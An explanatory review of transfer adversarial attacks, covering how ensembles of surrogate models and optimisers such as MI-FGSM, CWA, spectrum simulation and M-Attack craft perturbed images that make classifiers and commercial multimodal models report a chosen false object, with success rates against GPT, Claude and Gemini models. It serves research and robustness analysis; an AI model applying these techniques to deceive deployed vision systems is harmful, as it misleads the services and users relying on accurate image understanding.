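# Scaling laws for black-box transfer attacks with ensembles of surrogate models

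## What is a transfer attack, and why attack many models at once?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model produces a wrong output for it, though people still see what the image originally showed. A transfer attack makes adversarial examples for a target model that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker optimises the alteration on surrogate models, whose weights are available, and then presents the image to the target model without further changes.

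In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Yanpei Liu, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2016) tried a transfer attack on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, knowing nothing about its model or training data. They first sent it a photograph of a pug, and the labels it returned included "pug", "adorable" and "purebred". They then altered the photograph so that their own models would call it a sea lion, and sent it again. This time the labels included "sea seal" and "ocean".

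This was a targeted attack, which must produce one chosen wrong answer, in this case the target class "sea lion". An untargeted attack is much easier because any answer other than "pug" counts as success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial examples that achieve the attacker's aim. With a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, success is easy to check. A multimodal model, a language model that also takes images as input, answers in free text, so researchers have to define success before they can measure the ASR. Such a model typically has a vision encoder, which turns the image into a vector for the language model to work on. CLIP is a widely used open family of models with such encoders, which can also serve as surrogates.

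The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Success rates are hard to compare across different budgets. Yanpei Liu and colleagues measured root-mean-square distortion instead of capping the change to each pixel. For their targeted ensemble images, it averaged about 30 on the same 0–255 scale, far more than 8/255 permits.

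An attacker with white-box access can read a model's weights and compute its gradient with respect to the image, which shows, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would make "sea lion" more or less likely. An attacker with black-box access can't do this, but can query the target model with many variants of the pug, watch how the answers shift, and keep the changes that help. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, note that query attacks usually succeed more often than transfer attacks, but that a targeted query attack can need millions of queries if it searches over the whole image. A transfer attack needs no queries while the attacker is making the image, but it is unreliable. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 contest, anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial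 examples carry over to another model, depending on the models and the data.

Some hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries to the target model. Cai and colleagues used the target's responses to adjust the weights of 20 surrogates, and passed 90% targeted success with about three queries per image. Because the method depends on this feedback, its results do not show how successful an attack can be with surrogates alone.

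### The ideal objective and the practical one

Suppose the attacker wants every image classifier there is to call the pug a sea lion. Chuan Liu, Huanran Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, write this aim as

$$\min_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Here x₀ is the original photograph, x is the altered one, and y is the target class. F is the set of all classifiers, and f is any one of them. The loss L falls as the probability the model gives to "sea lion" rises. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. E is the average over F, and the condition on the right is the perturbation budget, which allows no pixel value to differ from the original by more than ε.

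Nobody can compute that average, since it runs over models the attacker has never seen, the target model among them. The attacker therefore collects T surrogates and minimises the average loss over those:

$$\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}(f_i(x),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

T is the ensemble size. If three surrogates assign "sea lion" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and the average is 2.53. The third model contributes most of this loss, so the attacker gains more by raising its "sea lion" probability than by raising the first model's further. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the average loss on the true label, "pug".

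*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much the attacker loses by using surrogates in place of the whole population of models. For untargeted attacks, it defines the transferability error as the highest average loss over all models that any image within the budget can reach, minus the average loss of the image the attacker found. It proves that this error is at most twice the largest gap, over possible images, between the average loss over all models and the average over the surrogates. If that gap is small, the attacker's image is guaranteed an average loss close to the best possible. With only three or four surrogates, though, there is little reason to expect a small gap.

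### Surrogates as training data

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares making an adversarial example to training a model. A developer wants low error on all future data but has only a finite training set, so they minimise the error on that. In a transfer attack, the surrogate models are the training set and the unseen target model is the test set. The attacker adjusts the image's 150,528 pixel values and keeps the models' weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training.

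The comparison also suggests that an adversarial image can overfit to a single surrogate, just as a model can overfit to a single training example, and Dong and colleagues found this effect. They attacked one surrogate, the classifier Inception v3, with an untargeted attack at a budget of 16/255. One large step along the gradient fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and a related but unseen model, Inception v4, on 28.2%. Ten smaller steps, which follow the surrogate's loss much more closely, fooled Inception v3 on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8%.

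The standard way to reduce overfitting in machine learning is to add more data, which here means more surrogates. But training sets run to millions of items, while there are far fewer good public classifiers, and many of them were trained on the same photo collection, ImageNet. A twentieth surrogate may therefore add less new information than a classifier drawn at random from all classifiers would.

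### Eight years of small ensembles

Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer between models in 2013, using small pictures of handwritten digits. Yanpei Liu and colleagues later tested it on ImageNet, with five classifiers and 100 photographs. Untargeted examples optimised on one classifier fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples made the second classifier give the chosen label at most 4% of the time. When the researchers optimised each image on four of the classifiers together, the fifth gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, depending on which classifier they held out.

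The ensemble images were more heavily distorted than the single-model ones, but extra distortion had not helped the single-model attack, so the gain probably came from the ensemble. The choice of surrogates may matter as much as their number. Three of the five classifiers were ResNets. When one of these was the held-out model, the other two remained among the surrogates, and the attack succeeded 38% to 46% of the time. Against the other two models, which had no relatives among the five, it succeeded 24% and 11% of the time.

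The same study partly explains why transfer happens. The gradients of different models were almost perpendicular to one another, so the direction that most quickly moved an image away from the label "pug" differed from model to model. But the models' boundaries around the correct label lined up well, so an image that moves far enough to cross one model's boundary often crosses the others' too.

Dong and colleagues refined the method a year later. They compared averaging three quantities across the surrogates: losses, output probabilities, and logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Averaging logits worked best. With three surrogates and momentum, which the next heading explains, it produced untargeted attacks that fooled a held-out Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 81.9% for averaging losses. The method won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest, using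 eight surrogates in the untargeted track. It also had some success against models that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data to make a model resist them.

After that, the methods changed more than the ensembles did. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) and *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) both report ensemble results with four surrogates. They have three of those models in common, and Dong and colleagues had already used the same three in 2017. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) combined surrogates with a method that reduces the variance between their gradients. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and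 colleagues (2025) report that earlier work typically used fewer than five surrogates. They explain that each surrogate needs its own gradient at every step, so time and memory grow with the number of surrogates, T, and twenty surrogates need five times as much of both as four.

The analogy gave a reason to use more surrogates, and scattered evidence showed that a few worked better than one, but nobody had measured how success changed as the number grew. It might level off after a handful of models or keep rising. Chuan Liu and colleagues took their cue from large language models, whose loss falls predictably as developers add data and parameters. They assembled 64 classifiers to test whether attacks behave similarly. In a paper first posted in November 2024, they reported that success against the unseen model rises with the logarithm of T, the number of surrogates.

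### Three optimisers

A large ensemble helps only if the attacker can find one image that fools every model in it. The experiments draw on three earlier methods for finding such an image.

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, comes from Dong and colleagues. The attacker starts from the original photograph and changes it in small steps, and instead of following only the latest gradient keeps a running total g of all the gradients so far:

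$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t,y)\|_1}.$$

Here t is the step number, and μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep. Dong and colleagues got the best transfer with μ at about 1, which keeps all of them. The division puts all gradients on the same scale. At each step, every pixel value moves up or down by a small fixed amount, and the sign of its entry in g determines which direction helps the attack. The parts of the gradient specific to one model's loss tend to change direction from step to step, so they partly cancel in the total, while parts that keep the same direction build up. In the Inception test above, momentum raised success on the unseen Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%.

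Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, began from the shape of the loss. Think of a landscape in which the pixel values give the position and the loss gives the height. Each surrogate has its own landscape, with a valley floor pᵢ somewhere near the current image. Close to that floor,

$$\mathcal{L}(f_i(x),y)\approx \mathcal{L}(f_i(p_i),y)+\tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i),$$

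where the matrix Hᵢ describes how sharply the valley walls curve. Chen and colleagues argue that there is little to gain on the height of the floor, since neural networks tend to have local minima about as low as the global one. That leaves the last term, which is small when the valleys are flat and when their floors lie close to x. Both properties should help against an unseen model, whose valley will sit in a slightly different place: a flat valley forgives the offset, and floors that cluster make a large offset less likely. The formal bound behind this assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated, which is plausible but not something they prove.

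Their Common Weakness Attack (CWA) pursues the two properties separately. To favour flat regions of the loss, it first moves to a nearby image with a worse loss and computes the descent direction there. To bring the surrogates' minima closer together, it takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, then moves the image along the total displacement. This favours directions on which the gradients agree. Each iteration takes twice as much computation as one of MI-FGSM, but CWA still did better with half the iterations. Chen and colleagues used six surrogates and presented the method as a way to get more out of a small number of models. Chuan Liu and colleagues needed it because, under plain averaging, gradients increasingly cancel as more models are added.

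Spectrum simulation addresses the shortage of surrogates. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, observed that different models rely on different spatial frequencies in the same picture, from the broad outline of the pug to the fine texture of its coat. Random changes to the frequencies can therefore make one surrogate respond somewhat as another model would:

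$$R(x)=D^{-1}\big(D(x+\xi)\odot M\big).$$

D is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, and D⁻¹ turns the result back into an image. The attacker adds slight random noise ξ and multiplies the strength of each wave by its own random factor from M, a little above or below 1. The attacker then averages the gradients over several such copies. These gradients all come from one set of weights, so the copies are a weaker substitute for separate models. Chen and colleagues say that surrogates derived from an existing model are typically less effective than ordinary ones.

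Chuan Liu and colleagues combined spectrum simulation with CWA and momentum as SSA-CWA. For each surrogate in turn, it averages the gradient over the frequency-altered copies, adds the result to a running momentum and takes a small step. After the last surrogate, the total displacement updates a second momentum, which sets the image's next move. Adding spectrum simulation to CWA and momentum raised targeted success against the classifier Swin-v2 from 44% to 65% with "car" as the target class, and against a ResNet-50 from 69% to 79%. Because changing the optimiser can raise success this much, it has to stay fixed while T varies, or its effect can't be separated from that of T.

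## How does success grow as surrogates are added?

Chuan Liu and colleagues took their 64 surrogates from two public libraries of pretrained classifiers. They repeatedly doubled the ensemble size from T = 1 to T = 64, choosing each ensemble's members at random, and ran SSA-CWA for 40 iterations at a budget of 8/255. In these targeted attacks, they altered 100 photographs from the 2017 contest to try to make classifiers label them as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. They tested the altered images on seven classifiers outside the pool, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models, and recorded the success rate and the average cross-entropy loss.

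When they plotted success against T on a logarithmic axis, the points fell roughly along straight lines:

$$\text{ASR}=\alpha\log T+C.$$

C is the success rate that the line gives for a single surrogate, because log 1 is 0. It varies with the attack settings, the models and the target class. For a given target class, the slope α reportedly depends only on the target model and is the same for models with the same architecture.

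Some invented numbers show what the formula implies. Suppose one surrogate succeeds 10% of the time and each doubling adds 8 percentage points:

| Surrogates (T) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (illustrative) | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 50% | 58% |

The second surrogate adds 8 percentage points to the success rate, as much as the last 32 combined. A success rate of 90% would take ten doublings, or 1,024 surrogates, and 98% would take 2,048. The number of surrogates needed grows exponentially with the target success rate.

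At 4,096 surrogates the same line would reach 106%, so a logarithm can describe the curve only below 100%. Chuan Liu and colleagues had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 for untargeted attacks, because success quickly reached 100% at larger budgets.

They also describe success and loss as "converging exponentially", which does not match a straight line in log T. A quantity that converges exponentially closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its limit with each added surrogate. A straight line in log T has no limit, and it changes by the same amount each time the number of surrogates doubles, so each new surrogate has less effect than the last.

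### How well the line fits

The mean squared error of the fitted lines, averaged over the target models, ranges from 0.0023 for "bird" to 0.0040 for "cat" and "car", with success measured from 0 to 1. The square roots are 0.048 and 0.063, so a typical point is 5 to 6 percentage points off its line. Chuan Liu and colleagues report a total improvement of over 30% against classifiers. If that means 30 percentage points over the six doublings, each doubling adds about 5 points, which is no more than the typical error.

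Some of the scatter is probably noise. A success rate near 50%, measured on 100 images, has a standard error of 5 points, although using the same images at every T would cancel part of this. The random choice of surrogates adds more scatter, especially in small ensembles, because a single surrogate may or may not resemble the target model. This second source disappears at T = 64 only because the ensemble includes the whole pool, so the experiment can't show how a different set of 64 would have done. With seven ensemble sizes and deviations this large, a gently flattening curve would probably fit about as well as a line.

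The pool is also less varied than its size suggests. It covers 26 architecture families, but five of them account for 31 of the 64 models: eight RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets, five ResNets and five vision transformers. All but two of the models had the same standard ImageNet training. A random ensemble of four usually contains four different families, but about three-quarters of the models added between T = 32 and T = 64 belong to families already in the ensemble.

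### Why the theorems do not give the law

Chuan Liu and colleagues also prove two theorems about what happens as T goes to infinity. Let 𝕃(x) be the average loss over all classifiers, x* the image that minimises it, and x̂ the image that minimises the average over T surrogates. Theorem 1 assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution and that x̂ approaches x* as T grows. It follows that

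$$\sqrt{T}\,(\hat{x}-x^*)\to\mathcal{N}\big(0,\;H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}\big),$$

$$T\,\big(\mathbb{L}(\hat{x})-\mathbb{L}(x^*)\big)\to\tfrac12\|S\|^2,\qquad S\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,\;H^{-1/2}\Sigma H^{-1/2}\big).$$

Here N(0, ·) is a normal distribution with mean zero. H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of 𝕃 at x* and describes how sharply the loss curves there. Σ is the covariance of the individual models' gradients at x* and describes how much the gradients vary between models.

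The gradients of all classifiers average to zero at x*. The average over T randomly drawn surrogates differs slightly from zero there, and by the central limit theorem this error shrinks as 1/√T. The error shifts the surrogates' optimum x̂ away from x* by a proportional distance, so that distance also shrinks as 1/√T. The loss rises with the square of the distance near its minimum, so the loss gap shrinks as 1/T.

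Theorem 2 covers cross-entropy loss, for which Chuan Liu and colleagues take Σ to equal H. The two matrices then cancel, and the average gap depends only on T and on D, the number of pixel values:

$$\mathbb{L}(\hat{x})-\mathbb{L}(x^*)\approx\frac{D}{2T}.$$

Here D is 150,528, so the predicted gap with 64 surrogates is 1,176, while the losses measured on the target models lie between 0 and 10. Reducing the predicted gap to 1 would take about 75,000 surrogates.

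Several of the theorems' assumptions fail. For example, the surrogates are not independent draws, as Chuan Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the theorems as a sign of convergence that has no direct connection to the measured results.

The proof also sets the gradient to zero at both x* and x̂, which is right only if the best image lies strictly inside the perturbation budget. When each pixel value can move by at most 8, many values will probably sit at the limit, where the gradient is not zero because moving further would still lower the loss. A pixel value at the same limit in both images adds nothing to the distance between them, so the effective D could be far smaller than 150,528.

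The equality of Σ and H is doubtful too. If p is the probability that a model gives to the target class, the loss is −ln p, and its second derivatives are

$$\nabla^2\mathcal{L}=\nabla\mathcal{L}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\top}-\frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

Averaging both sides over all models at x* gives H on the left and Σ as the first term on the right, so H equals Σ only if the last term averages to zero. It does in ordinary maximum-likelihood statistics, because the labels are random and follow the model's own probabilities. In a transfer attack, the label is fixed and the models vary, so the last term need not average to zero.

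Even if every assumption held, the theorems would predict a 1/T curve rather than a logarithmic one. Under a 1/T rule, going from one surrogate to eight closes seven-eighths of the loss gap, while going from 32 to 64 closes less than 2% of the original gap. Under a logarithm, every doubling helps equally. The theorems also concern average loss, whereas success depends on whether the target class scores highest for a particular image.

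Yao and colleagues do without the independence assumption. They bound the transferability error, the shortfall in average loss compared with the best possible image, for untargeted attacks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{transferability error}\;\le\;4R_T+\sqrt{\frac{a\,\beta^2}{T}\,\ln\frac{b\,K}{\delta}}\,,$$

where β is the largest possible loss and a and b are constants. R_T measures how easily one image can have a high loss on a random half of the surrogates and a low loss on the rest. For simple fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that it is at most proportional to 1/√T. K measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another, and equals 1 when they are independent.

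With independent surrogates, the whole bound therefore shrinks as 1/√T for such networks. But if K grows exponentially as related models are added, its logarithm grows in proportion to T, which cancels the division by T, and the second term stops shrinking. The bound thus gives a reason why adding related models might help less than adding unrelated ones. However, it is only an upper limit on the error and does not imply a logarithmic law for success.

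### Number and diversity

Researchers use "diversity" to mean several things. Yao and colleagues mean the variance of the surrogates' predictions on the same adversarial example. For squared-error loss, they show that an image's average loss is the loss of the mean prediction plus this variance, so more disagreement helps the attack if the mean prediction stays equally wrong. They attacked a ResNet-18 with up to 18 small networks on three datasets of simple images. The attacks succeeded more often as they added networks, but the variance contributed little. On one dataset, it was about a hundredth of the loss of the mean prediction.

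Architectural diversity had a clearer effect in an untargeted test by Yang and colleagues, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Attacks built on four VGGs fooled eight target models 65.6% of the time on average, compared with 76.5% for four DenseNets and 78.5% for a mix of four families. The mix did best even though the VGG and DenseNet ensembles each contained one of the target models, which should have favoured them.

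For a single target model, the choice of surrogates can matter much more. With three convolutional networks as surrogates, the attack fooled DeiT-B, a vision transformer, on 58.8% of images. Adding a fourth convolutional network raised success to 63.7% or 66.9%, depending on the network. Adding a vision transformer instead raised it to 84.4% or 93.8%. A formula that contains only T, the number of surrogates, can't account for the difference between these four-surrogate ensembles.

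### Gradient conflict

Large ensembles may also be harder to attack. When Chuan Liu and colleagues ran MI-FGSM with up to 30 surrogates, the average gradient after ten steps shrank as surrogates were added. They call this gradient conflict and warn that it can stop the optimisation. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary classifiers point in roughly random directions and cancel out. With "cat" as the target class, they found the straight line only for methods that reduce this conflict, such as CWA. Success under MI-FGSM still rose with more surrogates, but it lagged behind. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes a related method that adjusts each surrogate's weight to reduce such conflicts.

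Geometry explains some of the shrinkage. If T gradients of equal length are all perpendicular, their average is 1/√T as long as each one, or half as long for four surrogates and an eighth as long for 64. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of different surrogates are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.006, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. But a shorter average does not by itself slow MI-FGSM, because the attack divides the gradient by its size and moves each pixel value by a fixed amount. The attack stalls only if the average also loses its useful direction.

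Gradient conflict evidently mattered little in the main experiment by Yang and colleagues. With plain momentum averaging, success against eight target models rose from 72.6% with 4 surrogates to 93.2% with 20, or about 9 points per doubling. CWA with 4 surrogates reached 73.2%, only 0.6 points above plain averaging. However, these attacks were untargeted and had twice the perturbation budget that Chuan Liu and colleagues allowed. Gradient conflict may matter more when every surrogate has to give the same wrong answer and the budget is smaller.

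The number of steps complicates the comparison between methods. SSA-CWA takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, so its 40 iterations amount to 40 small steps with one surrogate and 2,560 with 64. MI-FGSM takes 40 steps regardless of ensemble size. Chuan Liu and colleagues did not control for this difference, so some of the gain they credit to extra surrogates could come from the extra steps. Running a small ensemble for more iterations would separate the two effects.

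### Gains per doubling in other experiments

Later work also finds that more surrogates help. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that success rose for every ensemble attack it compared as the number of surrogates went from four to six to eight. Findings are less consistent on the shape of the growth curve.

The slope depends on the attack method as well as the target model. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, going from 4 to 20 surrogates raised the success rate of momentum averaging by 20.6 points. Spectrum simulation gained only 5.1 points against the same target models, because it started at 92.6% and had little room to improve. The method can also matter more than the number of surrogates. The attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fooled commercial multimodal models more often with one surrogate than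 an older method did with three. Adding a fourth surrogate to the newer attack raised its success rate by less than a point.

Yang and colleagues also tested larger pools with their Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), which attacks a new random subset of the surrogates at each step rather than all of them. They drew four surrogates per step and enlarged the pool from 4 to 40. Success rose quickly until the pool reached 20 surrogates, and more slowly after that.

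This slowdown is weaker evidence of saturation than it looks, because the attack had only ten steps and could not make full use of a large pool. Yang and colleagues give a formula by which it would use about 18 different models from a pool of 20 and about 26 from a pool of 40. Doubling the pool therefore increased the number of models used by less than half. They did not test plain averaging beyond 20 surrogates.

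Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, provide a test that extends to 64 surrogates, all of them CLIP encoders. They measured success on nine other encoders, averaged over eight image collections:

| Encoders in the pool | Success rate | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | – |
| 16 | 69.2% | 5.2 points |
| 32 | 73.6% | 4.4 points |
| 64 | 75.6% | 2.0 points |

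If success followed a logarithmic law, the last column would be constant. Some of its decline is a ceiling effect, since success on one of the collections had already reached 97.5% with 16 encoders. On ImageNet, however, success rose from 56.0% to 62.8% and then only to 63.4%, still well below 100%.

The design differs from that of Chuan Liu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues added a single untargeted alteration to every image, at a budget of 12/255, instead of optimising each image separately. They measured success as the share of the encoder's original accuracy that the attack destroyed. They also attacked only some of the encoders at each step (4 from the pool of 16, 8 from 32 and 16 from 64). These results count against treating the logarithmic law as a general rule, but they do not refute it for classifiers, because a universal alteration may stop improving with fewer surrogates than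 one made for a particular photograph.

### What sampling does to the cost

An attacker who samples a fixed number of surrogates at each step can enlarge the pool without increasing the computation per step. Yang and colleagues' sampling method, SEA, drew 4 of 20 surrogates at each step and reached a success rate of 88.4%. Using all 20 reached 93.2% but took about five times as much computation. An ordinary ensemble of four, which took about as much computation as SEA, reached 72.6%.

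Huang and colleagues found a similar saving with their pool of 16 encoders. Using all 16 at every step took 8.0 GPU-days, using four took 2.3, and using one took 0.3, with success comparable to the best result for that pool. Their method favours the encoders that the current alteration fools least, but occasionally tries neglected ones. This selection rule accounts for only a small part of the success, since it reached 69.2% with the pool of 16, compared with 66.9% when encoders were picked at random.

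## Does keeping a model closed protect it?

A company that offers a multimodal model only through an app or API prevents white-box attacks but not transfer attacks. Transfer attacks could still fail if the hidden model differs enough from every surrogate, and commercial developers often keep their architectures and training data secret.

### Classifiers as surrogates

Chuan Liu and colleagues first tested images they had optimised on ordinary classifiers against three open multimodal models, LLaVA-v1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. Each model described the images, and GPT-4 judged the descriptions. An attack succeeded only if GPT-4 judged that the description stated that the target class was present and did not mention low image quality, noise or modification.

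The second question was meant to exclude badly distorted images. But GPT-4 was given only a model's description of each image, so a distorted image could pass if that description left out the distortion.

Attack success again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates. With few surrogates, it was similarly low for all three models, but how fast it rose varied widely between models and between target classes. Phi-3-vision was the hardest to fool, although it is the smallest of the three.

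All three models resisted the attack better than the classifiers had. Chuan Liu and colleagues attribute this to multimodal training, which they believe produces more robust representations. It may also be because the surrogates and the earlier target models were all ImageNet classifiers, so they had more in common with each other than with a multimodal model. Another possible reason is that the success criterion was harder to meet than a change of label.

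### Matching a picture instead of a label

For their second experiment, they replaced the classifiers with 12 open vision encoders, nearly all from the CLIP family. Developers train CLIP on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, known as embeddings. These encoders don't output class probabilities, so the attacker needs a different loss. The attacker chooses a reference picture of the target class, x_tar, and alters the original photograph until its embedding points in nearly the same direction:

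$$\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_i(x),\,f_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Here fᵢ is the i-th image encoder, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction. If three encoders give similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the average loss is 0.5. Each similarity compares two vectors from the same encoder, so the encoders do not need to share a coordinate system. The reference picture can show anything, so the attacker is not limited to a fixed list of classes.

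The language model in a multimodal system has learned to describe pictures from the vision encoder's output. If that output resembles the output for a cat, the language model will probably describe a cat. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about the language model, as long as pictures that produce similar outputs in the surrogates also do so in the hidden encoder.

Open models provide some direct evidence of this resemblance. Nie and colleagues passed 1,000 captioned photographs through several models and compared which pictures each model represented as alike. A large CLIP encoder resembled the vision encoder of InternVL-3.5, an open multimodal model, and the match was closer in some late layers than in the final layer. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a closed model, so the main evidence that it shares this representation is that the attacks work.

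### What the 90% figure covers

Chuan Liu and colleagues tested the new images on six commercial and three open models, all from around 2024. They report success rates of over 90% against GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and over 80% against the other commercial models. These figures use a looser criterion, in which GPT-4 checks only whether the description mentions the target class. A description of a dog with a faint outline of a cat behind it would count as a success for "cat". At a budget of 8/255, success rates were about 10% higher under this criterion than under the one that includes the question about image quality.

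The results also depend heavily on the budget and the target class:

| Target class | GPT-4o, 8/255 | GPT-4o, 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 56% | 91% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 18% | 42% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 41% | 79% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 37% | 74% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 38% | 80% |
| Average | 47% | 86% | 38% | 73% |

Against GPT-4o, three of the five classes exceed 90% at the larger budget, and none exceeds 58% at the smaller one. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only "cat" exceeds 80%.

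"Car" had the lowest success rate on all nine models. In the classifier experiment, Chuan Liu and colleagues suggested that some classes, such as deer, are less well represented in the training data. That probably doesn't explain the result for cars, which are common in photographs. A reference picture that was hard to match could have lowered success on all nine models.

The scaling curves were measured under different conditions, with the 8/255 budget, the stricter criterion and at most 12 surrogates, which is fewer than four doublings. Under these conditions, success passed 30% for most target classes. The curves therefore don't show how success approached 90% at the larger budget, or whether fewer encoders would have been enough.

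Keeping the weights secret made no visible difference in this experiment. At 16/255, success averaged 82% against the six commercial models and 80% against the three open ones, which the attackers also treated as black boxes. At 8/255 the averages were 45% and 40%.

### Perturbations that resemble the target class

The alterations look more like the target class as the ensemble grows. Chuan Liu and colleagues also made images with 64 classifiers at a budget of 64/255, which makes the changes easy to see. Cat fur, tyres, ships' cargo, antlers and feathers appear in them, blended into the textures of the original photographs. The researchers conclude that a large ensemble steers the attack toward features that many models associate with the class. This is plausible, since features specific to one surrogate contribute little to the average, but the evidence is a selection of pictures rather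 than a measurement of resemblance.

Evidence from failed attacks supports the same conclusion. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined images from earlier methods that had not fooled commercial models. The alterations were spread almost evenly over the image and showed little recognisable detail. About 20% of the models' responses were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

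A model that mentions a deer is partly right if the altered photograph contains faint antlers. Nie and colleagues recorded a similarly mixed case when they altered a photograph of a toy fire engine to resemble a picture of geese. Gemini 3.1 described the result as a composite image of a duck on top of a toy-like structure. A criterion that requires only a mention of a bird would count this as a success, even though the description also indicated that the image was odd.

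### Newer attacks and stricter criteria

Li and colleagues' M-Attack uses only three CLIP encoders. It compares random crops of the altered image with the reference picture, instead of always using the whole image. At 16/255, it succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without cropping, the altered images had embeddings closer to the reference picture's but fooled the commercial models least often, another example of the overfitting problem.

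M-Attack tries to reproduce a whole scene rather than a single class, so Li and colleagues judged success by comparing descriptions. The target model describes both the altered image and the reference picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled the reference pictures with keywords by hand. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of images, more than half the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

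Later papers use a threshold of 0.5. Their rating instructions define scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme but different descriptions, and scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, compared M-Attack with their own PRAF-Attack on 1,000 pairs of images. PRAF-Attack also matches the encoders' intermediate layers, and it adds two surrogates of other kinds to M-Attack's three. They repeated the count at stricter thresholds:

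| Similarity must exceed | M-Attack, GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 92.5% | 23.0% | 60.8% |
| 0.6 | 47.8% | 81.4% | 9.8% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 38.3% | 73.7% | 6.5% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 54.3% | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 20.6% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The images and the models' answers are the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces M-Attack's success on GPT-5.4 from 23.0% to 2.1%. The appropriate threshold depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants a model to report sheep instead of a boat may not care about the background, while someone who wants it to report a particular scene needs a much closer match.

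Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded far less often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but more often on Claude 4.7 (52.7%) than on Claude 4.6 (44.2%). PRAF-Attack also succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

In September 2026, Nie and colleagues reported higher rates with their method, O-Attack. It succeeded on 77.1% of images at 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5, averaged over ten models they call commercial. They also say that at least four of the ten have openly available weights: Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. O-Attack averaged 77% on those four and 81% on the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models, so closed weights again gave no apparent protection. The Gemini model was the lightweight Flash-Lite, so its result may not hold for larger Gemini models.

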